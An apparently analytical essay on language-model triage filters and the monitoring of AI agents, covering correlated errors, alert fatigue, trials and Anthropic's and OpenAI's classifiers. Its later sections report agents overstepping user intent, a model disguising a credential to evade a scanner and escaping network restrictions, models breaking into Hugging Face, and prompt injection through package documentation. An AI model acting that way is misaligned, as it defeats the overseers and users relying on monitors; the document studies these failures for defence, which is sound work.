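Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to test whether 15 open-weight models accepted false claims. Errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, the share was higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

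The formula shows why diversity helped so little. If two filters each miss 10% of dangers, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one filter with one that misses 5% would reduce them to 2.9%. For a team choosing a second model, recall therefore matters at least as much as which company made it.

Accurate models also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models share misconceptions, although the measure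 doesn't carry over to triage filters, which have only two verdicts and so always agree when both are wrong.

Adding more models helps less when their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

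Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The models all failed on 7.9% of programming problems. A triage team that dismissed alerts only by unanimous vote would still miss the share of dangers that every model wrongly dismissed.

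Some of these shared failures may come from errors in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few science questions that models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered wrongly with high confidence, and it lists flawed questions as one possible reason. The tests show that shared failures are common, but none used security alerts, so they don't give a rate for triage.

### Keeping an alert when any model objects

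Voting works better in triage than its results on legal questions suggest, because a triage team can choose which mistakes to risk. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but someone with a legal question can't tell which model to believe. A triage team doesn't need to know, because it can keep an alert if any model flags it as real.

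*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows the danger of requiring more agreement than that before keeping an alert. Its group of ten models reported a vulnerability only if at least six agreed. The group missed more vulnerabilities than most of the individual models did, including some that individual models had correctly detected, but it raised fewer false alarms when it judged whether code had been fixed.

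Keeping every alert that any model labels real would quickly fill the queue with false alarms as models are added. If each model keeps 6% of false alarms and the models' mistakes are independent, three models together keep 17% and 15 keep 60%. The rule also can't catch a danger that every model misses. *QuiLL* (2025) found several vulnerabilities that none of its models could explain correctly.

### Reassuring evidence gets less scrutiny

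Separate runs and different models can also fail on the same cases because they read the same wrong information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested how language models respond to true and false notes from a program-analysis tool. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and the version developers had fixed. Eleven model configurations from four vendors performed 16,572 audits.

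The tool listed risky operations, such as reading from an array, along with the checks that protected them and any missing protection. Liu and Gao then made some of these notes false. For false assurances, they wrote that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, for example by citing a line that only returned an error code. For false alarms, they wrote that a fixed function lacked a check it had. They compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference came from whether the notes were true.

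False assurances considerably reduced detection. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations, and they sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

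The written answers suggest a reason. Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Liu and Gao think that a claim that a check is missing prompts the model to look for it, while a claim that the check is present gives it a reason not to look. They didn't test this directly. But when they asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognize a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked.

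To compare models that differ in how readily they call code vulnerable, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards what the note claimed. They subtracted the effect of false alarms from that of false assurances, so a positive score means that false assurances had the larger effect. They developed this measure on four configurations, then wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven new models. The average score was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven scored above zero.

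False assurances don't lower detection in every test. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected by them in the main set of functions, but its detection rate fell by 11 points in a later set. Deepseek-chat's rate fell by 6 points there, a drop that could be due to chance.

Models check alarms, which is somewhat encouraging for triage because every alert is an alarm. But in the separate check, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of the tool's true warnings and only 2% of its true assurances. Those warnings described protection that a function didn't provide, and not all of them pointed to a vulnerability, so 45% isn't a miss rate. Still, a filter that made the same mistake would dismiss real dangers while appearing to check them carefully.

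Triage filters also receive assurances that a finding is harmless, such as a "not reachable" verdict from an incomplete call graph. If a team gives that verdict to three models, all three may become more likely to dismiss the finding, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Checking assurances separately

Presenting assurances to the model as claims to verify didn't reliably help. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, an increase that could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked this wording as the best of four on the same functions they used to measure its benefit, so luck probably inflated the first result. Printing the line of code that contradicted an assurance didn't help either.

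Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call audited the function with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. During development, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing the model that the code contradicted them.

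The verification step doubles the number of model calls, but missing a vulnerability is much worse. These tests don't show how well the step would work in a current triage system. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and they all saw single functions rather than whole programs. Liu and Gao also wrote the false assurances so that the function's own code would contradict them. A wrong "not reachable" verdict may come from overlooking a call in another file, which this check wouldn't find.

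### Prompts, attackers and measured recall

A filter's instructions can also make it miss more dangers in every run. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on C and C++ functions. When the prompt stressed the benefits of correctly identifying safe code, average recall was 25 points lower than with a neutral prompt. Stressing the harm from missed vulnerabilities left recall almost unchanged.

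The models' false alarms changed by about as much as their recall, so the prompt's wording affected how readily they flagged code more than how well they recognized vulnerabilities. A team setting up a triage filter may ask for fewer false alarms in the prompt, and running that prompt repeatedly won't correct the resulting bias.

People who control some of the text that a model reads can push it towards dismissing an alert, so a miss rate measured only on accidental dangers can be far too low. Suppose a filter misses 5% of accidental dangers and 80% of deliberate ones, and one danger in ten is deliberate. Its overall miss rate is 12.5%, but a test with only accidental dangers will give a rate of about 5%, however many it includes.

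The difference is larger when measured by harm. If a missed deliberate attack does ten times as much harm as a missed accidental bug, deliberate attacks account for about 95% of the expected harm in this example. If runs were independent, running the filter three times and dismissing only what all three runs dismiss would catch almost all the accidental bugs but still miss 51% of the deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a disguise that works can also reuse it, so one weakness in the filter can cause many misses.

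A team can test its filter on disguised dangers, but the result covers only the disguises the testers tried. If an outsider could have written the text behind an alert, it is safer to let the model rank the alert but not dismiss it.

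## Whether people catch more when there are fewer alerts

Running a filter several times and checking its evidence separately can reduce the number of dangers it misses, but it will usually still miss some. A team can still catch more dangers with the filter than without it if the people reading the shorter list recognize a larger share of the dangers in it.

Suppose reviewers catch a share h₁ of the dangers when they get every alert, and a share h₂ of the dangers that the filter keeps. A filter with recall R raises the total caught if

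R × h₂ > h₁.

If reviewers catch 60% of dangers without a filter and 90% of those a filter passes on, the filter's recall must exceed two thirds for them to catch more overall. With a recall of 60%, the total would fall to 54%. Since reviewers can't catch more than 100% of the dangers they are shown, the filter's recall must always be higher than the share they catch without it. A team that already catches 95% of dangers will therefore miss more if it adds a filter with 90% recall, however carefully it reads the shorter list.

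A rise in the catch rate from h₁ to h₂ doesn't prove that reviewers became more attentive. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 dangers, and a filter dismisses 20 of the 100. If they would have missed those 20 anyway, they still catch 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%, and no additional dangers are missed. If they would have caught all 20, they now catch only 40 of the 80, and would have to read more carefully to catch 60 again. A filter therefore does less harm when the dangers it dismisses are ones that reviewers would have missed.

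### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. People missed 7% of the targets in the first case and 30% in the second, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If a filter reversed that change for security reviewers, they would catch 93% of the dangers shown to them instead of 70%. The filter would then increase the total number caught if it passed on more than about 75% of all dangers.

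*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials in most of the rare-target conditions, and in 40% to 60% of trials in the comparison conditions. The filter in the thousand-alert example makes nearly the same change, raising the share of real alerts from 5% to 44%.

When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before answering "present", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change measurably. A shorter queue should therefore make reviewers more willing to call an alert real, so they would catch more dangers but also confirm more false alarms.

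Persuading reviewers to be less strict could bring the same benefit without a filter, but this has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including having people search in pairs and making them wait before answering. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether each answer was right, and it also produced more false alarms.

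Experience doesn't seem to protect people either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help in addition to shorter queues.

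The size of the effect in a security team is much less certain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Security reviewers rarely find out that quickly, so the effect on them may be smaller than in the laboratory. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals published the striking results and not the others. Finally, searching a picture takes seconds, while judging a warning can take 20 minutes of reasoning about code.

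### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have a similar problem with bedside monitors, which sound so often that staff stop responding promptly. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 50 of 11,745 alarms (about one in 235) required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

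A nurse may respond slowly to an alarm because they already know the patient is fine, so a slow response does not necessarily mean a missed emergency. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with less than one additional second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and the same increase was associated with about 21 additional seconds.

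Staff apparently stayed attentive to the alarms that the monitors marked as severe, which suggests that ranking alerts well could bring some of the benefit of dismissing them. But the records didn't show which alarms were true, and hours with many alarms probably also had many patients, so the study can't isolate the effect of false alarms.

The evidence that reducing alarms helps is also indirect. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) reviewed alarm management programs in intensive care in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* and found that they were associated with fewer unnecessary alarms and safer monitoring. Such programs usually change several things at once, so the reduction in alarms may not be why monitoring became safer.

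Real attacks are even rarer among the alerts in security operations centers, where analysts watch a company's networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large center where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Out of a million such alerts, 100 would be real, and the filter from the thousand-alert example would keep 90 of them along with about 60,000 false alarms. Only about one in 670 of the alerts left for analysts would still be real.

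That filter would save a lot of reading, but it might hardly change how analysts judge each alert, because real alerts would still be extremely rare. It would have to remove 99.8% of the false alarms to raise the share of real alerts to 5%. Few laboratory experiments have used targets rarer than 1%, so there is little experimental evidence about this range.

Companies such as Google and Coverity have limited false alarms because they believe people read alerts more carefully when fewer are false. Research on alert ranking often assumes this too. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets and concluded that the approach can reduce fatigue if analysts benefit from reviewing far fewer false alerts, but it did not test this benefit on analysts.

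### Filters for network alerts

Some recent tests of language models on network alerts measure how many attacks the filter misses, but don't include the people who review the alerts it passes on. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave models 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by attacks. The models could search the surrounding records before deciding. Five common ways of organizing their investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Even with the best of the five, reviewers who made no mistakes would catch at most 59.6%.

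The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. If reviewers catch 80% of attacks in the full stream, they would need to catch about 83% of those in the short list to do as well overall, which seems achievable. But the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so its recall on other attacks could be much lower.

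*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of a very large company's systems, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw and 31% to 44% of the attacks. Such a filter could help only if reviewers were already missing at least 31% of attacks.

The security company Sophos has reported better results from daily use, though its filter is a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that the filter removed 61% of alerts over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. If that rate is the share of important alerts lost, analysts who caught 80% before would need to catch only about 81% of those that remain to find as many as before. In all but two cases, the event behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts that the filter kept, so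 the share of attacks lost was smaller. Sophos's experts accepted the rate partly because they expect analysts to make more mistakes as their workload grows, but the paper doesn't measure whether analysts made fewer mistakes after the cut.

### A randomized trial with phishing emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft test in which 167 security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. Another group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, and the emails the agent considered malicious came first in the queue.

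The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono created some. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained five malicious ones, and he changed the agent's verdict on one of the five to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. This gave the agent a recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples.

Unaided analysts caught 79% of the malicious emails. Analysts using the agent caught 88% of the malicious emails it flagged, so the agent must flag about 90% of all malicious emails for them to match unaided analysts. With an agent that flags 80%, they catch only 70% overall. But analysts using the agent found about three times as many malicious emails per minute.

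After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the loss was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial does not rule out a serious loss. Bono's conclusion that productivity rose without reducing protection is therefore too strong.

The evidence that analysts read the remaining emails better is also weak. On the emails that the agent had correctly labeled malicious, analysts were right 88% of the time with its help and 82% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts also read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated what would have happened if they had seen only those that the agent labeled malicious. The trial therefore can't show how people would perform after weeks with a shorter queue.

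### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomized test of AI triage involved about 106,000 Swedish women being screened for breast cancer (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

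*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports an interim result of 44.3% less reading, which implies that only about 11% of examinations went to two readers.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

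Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next screening. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in cancers found between screenings was not. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that surfaced between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may still be valuable, and the paper's expert panel points out that most were small and invasive. But the trial is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than the two sensitivity figures suggest.

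The study is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without finding fewer cancers. It doesn't show that a filter can safely dismiss cases, because a radiologist still read every low-risk image. The AI was also an image-recognition network trained on mammograms, not a language model, and its marks may have helped as much as the change in workload did. A security team could copy the design by having one person read the low-scoring alerts and two people read the rest.

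### When reviewers trust the filter

A filter can also make its reviewers less careful. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails deliberately mislabeled as harmless, while unaided analysts missed 17%. Analysts who saw the verdicts were no more likely than unaided analysts to accept the agent's false alarms, so they were less careful mainly about emails it had labeled harmless.

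Bono takes this as a reason to hide dismissed emails, since analysts will usually agree with the agent. But his figures also support showing analysts every email. Analysts still caught 54% of the wrong dismissals, so the total caught would rise from 70% to about 81%, slightly more than they caught unaided. This takes nearly as much time as having no filter, but it may be worthwhile when a single miss could do serious harm.

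Security center staff worry about this kind of trust. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and almost all rated over-reliance highest among the risks of using language models. One manager described how people skip a review because the model has been working well, then skip it again until nobody notices that the model is making the decisions. Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards raising false alarms. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's answers.

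Trust in the filter does the most harm where people are supposed to catch its mistakes. If the filter hides the alerts it dismisses, trust can't make reviewers less careful with them, because reviewers never see them. Where a second person rechecks dismissals, as at Tencent, that person may start to approve them with little thought, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

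### Measuring the effect on a team's own reviewers

The balance also depends on what a company does with the time it saves. In the phishing trial, analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on each malicious email. A company that instead cuts its staff, or adds detectors until the queue is as long as before, gives reviewers no extra time per alert. Those reviewers will be just as tired, though they may still benefit from a higher share of real alerts.

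A team can measure the effect by mixing known dangers into the incoming alerts and assigning reviewers at random to the full or the filtered stream. It should count a known danger as missed whether the reviewer overlooked it or the filter removed it. If the true catch rates are 60% with the full stream and 72% with the filtered one, about 240 known dangers in each group give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The team will need more if a few reviewers do most of the reading, because the results will then depend partly on those reviewers' skill. The known dangers must also be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them, so the test will take a long time. A long test is also better because an afternoon's experiment would not reveal the gradual loss of care that the manager described.

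## Language models as filters in the monitoring of AI agents

AI agents take far more actions than the people who use them can check. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). If a person needed one hour to check a day of an agent's work, checking all of it would take more than three hours of each person's day, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions.

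Companies leave most of the checking of AI agents' actions to language models. Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's action before it runs, so a dangerous action wrongly judged safe will run immediately. OpenAI's monitors watch what its internal agents do and alert people to anything suspicious.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is mainly meant to stop Claude Code from doing more than the user wanted. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a codebase). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

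Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. Auto mode also follows the user's permission rules, except for broad ones that would let the agent run any code. Most other actions, such as running shell commands and fetching web pages, go to the two-stage classifier.

Both stages use the same model and the same prompt except for the last instruction. The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch a danger the first stage missed.

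Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It leaves out the contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic included this material in a test, the classifier got worse at catching overreach.

Leaving it out means that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

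### What the second stage saves and costs

Anthropic's error rates for the two stages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages | Effect of the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 850 blocked | 40 blocked | 810 fewer mistaken blocks |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 3 or 4 missed | 9 missed | 5 or 6 more misses |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 18 missed | 57 missed | 39 more misses |

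The second stage wrongly cleared five or six of the 48 or 49 overreaching actions that reached it. With so few cases, its true miss rate on such actions could be between about 4% and 25%.

The value of the second stage depends on how often agents overreach. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, the second stage prevents about 780 mistaken blocks for each additional overreach it lets through. If one action in 100 is an overreach, it prevents only about 77.

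Mistakenly blocking an agent's action does less harm than a false alarm in code scanning, because nobody has to read it. The agent is told why the action was refused and usually finds another way to do the task. Under the cost rule, that would justify blocking even actions that are very unlikely to be harmful.

Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Mistaken blocks would reach 20 after an average of about 235 ordinary actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore makes long unattended sessions practical.

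Counting blocks doesn't show how many dangers the classifier stops. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is effective. But if auto mode mistakenly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so false alarms could account for nearly all of Gusto's figure.

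### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

Filters for code warnings make a similar mistake when they find a safety check and don't examine whether it covers every case. A conventional code analyzer can sometimes determine whether it does, but no analyzer can work out what a user meant by "clean up". Anthropic found no change to the prompt that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

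For some actions, a fixed rule can remove the need to judge whether the user consented. There are now actions that auto mode's classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or passwords to outside destinations. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier still has to recognize that an action would send data out.

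Anthropic has also given the classifier more of the facts that determine how harmful an action would be. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier gets information about whether the repository is public. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier gets a list of what has changed.

### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team Claude Code plans, citing the experiment in which paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured.

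Each tester saw one dangerous command, and the published totals are enough to work out how often people and the classifier agreed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person check commands as well as the classifier would have stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. This conclusion is less certain if many testers saw the same command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were.

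Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused only about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop looks like alarm fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers did so badly, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

Developers might be more careful with their own code. In real use, they approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic suggests that many click without reading. The figure alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% if fewer than 3% of the requests were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically, but they may have more reason to disagree with a plan than with a single command.

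Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall, at 0.072% of sessions compared with 0.063%.

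### The person replaced or the loss that remains

People are the right comparison for the classifier when a team is choosing who should approve an agent's commands. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 116. The classifier would let through as many as the testers did only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. This margin matters because auto mode lets agents do more work unattended.

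The comparison depends on what the classifier replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and for their users every dangerous command the classifier blocks is a gain. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. A reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous commands would do better than the classifier did in either test.

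A classifier can miss fewer dangerous commands than people do and still miss more than a company can accept. Suppose an agent with access to a production database, which holds a company's live data, attempts ten destructive commands a year. If the classifier misses 11%, about one will get through. The testers would have let through between eight and nine, but one is still too many if the company can't tolerate losing the database even once.

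Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although participants in one test refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers will probably do better if they get only a few requests and know that each is serious. Fewer requests alone won't be enough, since participants did badly even early in their sessions.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but objects that 11% of dangerous commands still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. For example, a software package's documentation might tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup command that downloads a program to steal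 data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

Stress tests of auto mode by outside groups have given very different results. In one, no prompt injections succeeded in 720 attempts per model, but injections rarely succeeded against these models even without auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

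Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This reduces L, the loss from a missed danger in the cost rule, even if the filter misses every attack. For example, an agent that can't read customer records can't leak them. But some tasks require that access. Anthropic notes that people have to configure an isolated environment for each new capability, and that giving an agent network access breaks the isolation. A team could restrict access where the task allows it and use the classifier to monitor the access that remains.

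### OpenAI's internal monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from tests in which staff provoked bad behavior. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare cases such as an agent that consistently schemes against its users.

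Moderate alerts were therefore rare, at no more than about one in 20,000 trajectories. The absence of highest-level alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor caught only one in ten of the most serious cases, there would be about a 12% chance that 20 such cases produced no alert. If it always rated one type of serious case too low, any number of those cases could have occurred without a highest-level alert.

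As a check on what the monitor might have missed, OpenAI noted that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it would measure recall only if employees were as likely to notice the dangers the monitor missed as those it caught.

Suppose there were 100 incidents, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and employees reported only 20, all of them obvious. A monitor that catches all the obvious incidents and none of the subtle ones would catch every reported incident, although its recall is only 60%.

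Anthropic's test with 1,053 people shows the same bias in real figures. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people refused. Someone who knew only about those 143 would conclude that it caught 96% of dangerous commands, but it caught 89% of the full set. People had approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

The 17% miss rate for auto mode could be too low for a similar reason. The 52 overreaching actions in the test came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore excluded overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to catch.

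### Harm spread over many actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognize it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a filter that judged one action at a time might have approved them all.

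A block can also give a persistent agent information about what the filter detects. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting past a filter, an agent that tried three different ways would get past it 43% of the time. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block, but this only helps if the agent follows it.

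OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged all the misses low in severity.

That is weak evidence about recall. The tasks came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, the model didn't always repeat them, and the published account gives no counts. Some of the severity ratings are also debatable. One miss rated "low-severity" was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before doing any damage. To judge how dangerous its misses are, a team should rate what an action could have done as well as what it did.

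Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that the model escaped its restrictions mostly to finish and report tasks, which made the escapes easy to notice. In one case, it got around its network restrictions to post results on a public website. If it had also escaped for other reasons, OpenAI might not have found out. Mowshowitz welcomes the monitoring but objects to relying on it while the model keeps trying to get around restrictions, because future models will be better at doing so.

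### Stopping work unless the alert is false

OpenAI tightened its monitoring again in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a system in which classifiers read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and send anomalies to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use. High-priority alerts go immediately to security and research staff, who have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

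This is close to the strict policy of dismissing an alert only after ruling out the danger. It is practical here because a pause is usually reversible and people don't have to prove that the danger is real before acting. But the rule applies only to alerts that reach staff, so it doesn't require a pause when an automated investigator wrongly dismisses an anomaly. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the models it watches.

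OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that, by late October, had four automated layers before the human response: classifiers on internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. If each layer forwarded 95% of the dangers it received, only 81% of dangers would reach people.

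OpenAI's investigators read the agent's reasoning, which auto mode deliberately withholds from its classifier. Reasoning can expose a harmful purpose behind steps that look harmless. The model that disguised the credential wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. But reasoning can also contain a persuasive excuse. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look innocent, while one that ignores it can catch an agent whose reasoning hides its purpose.

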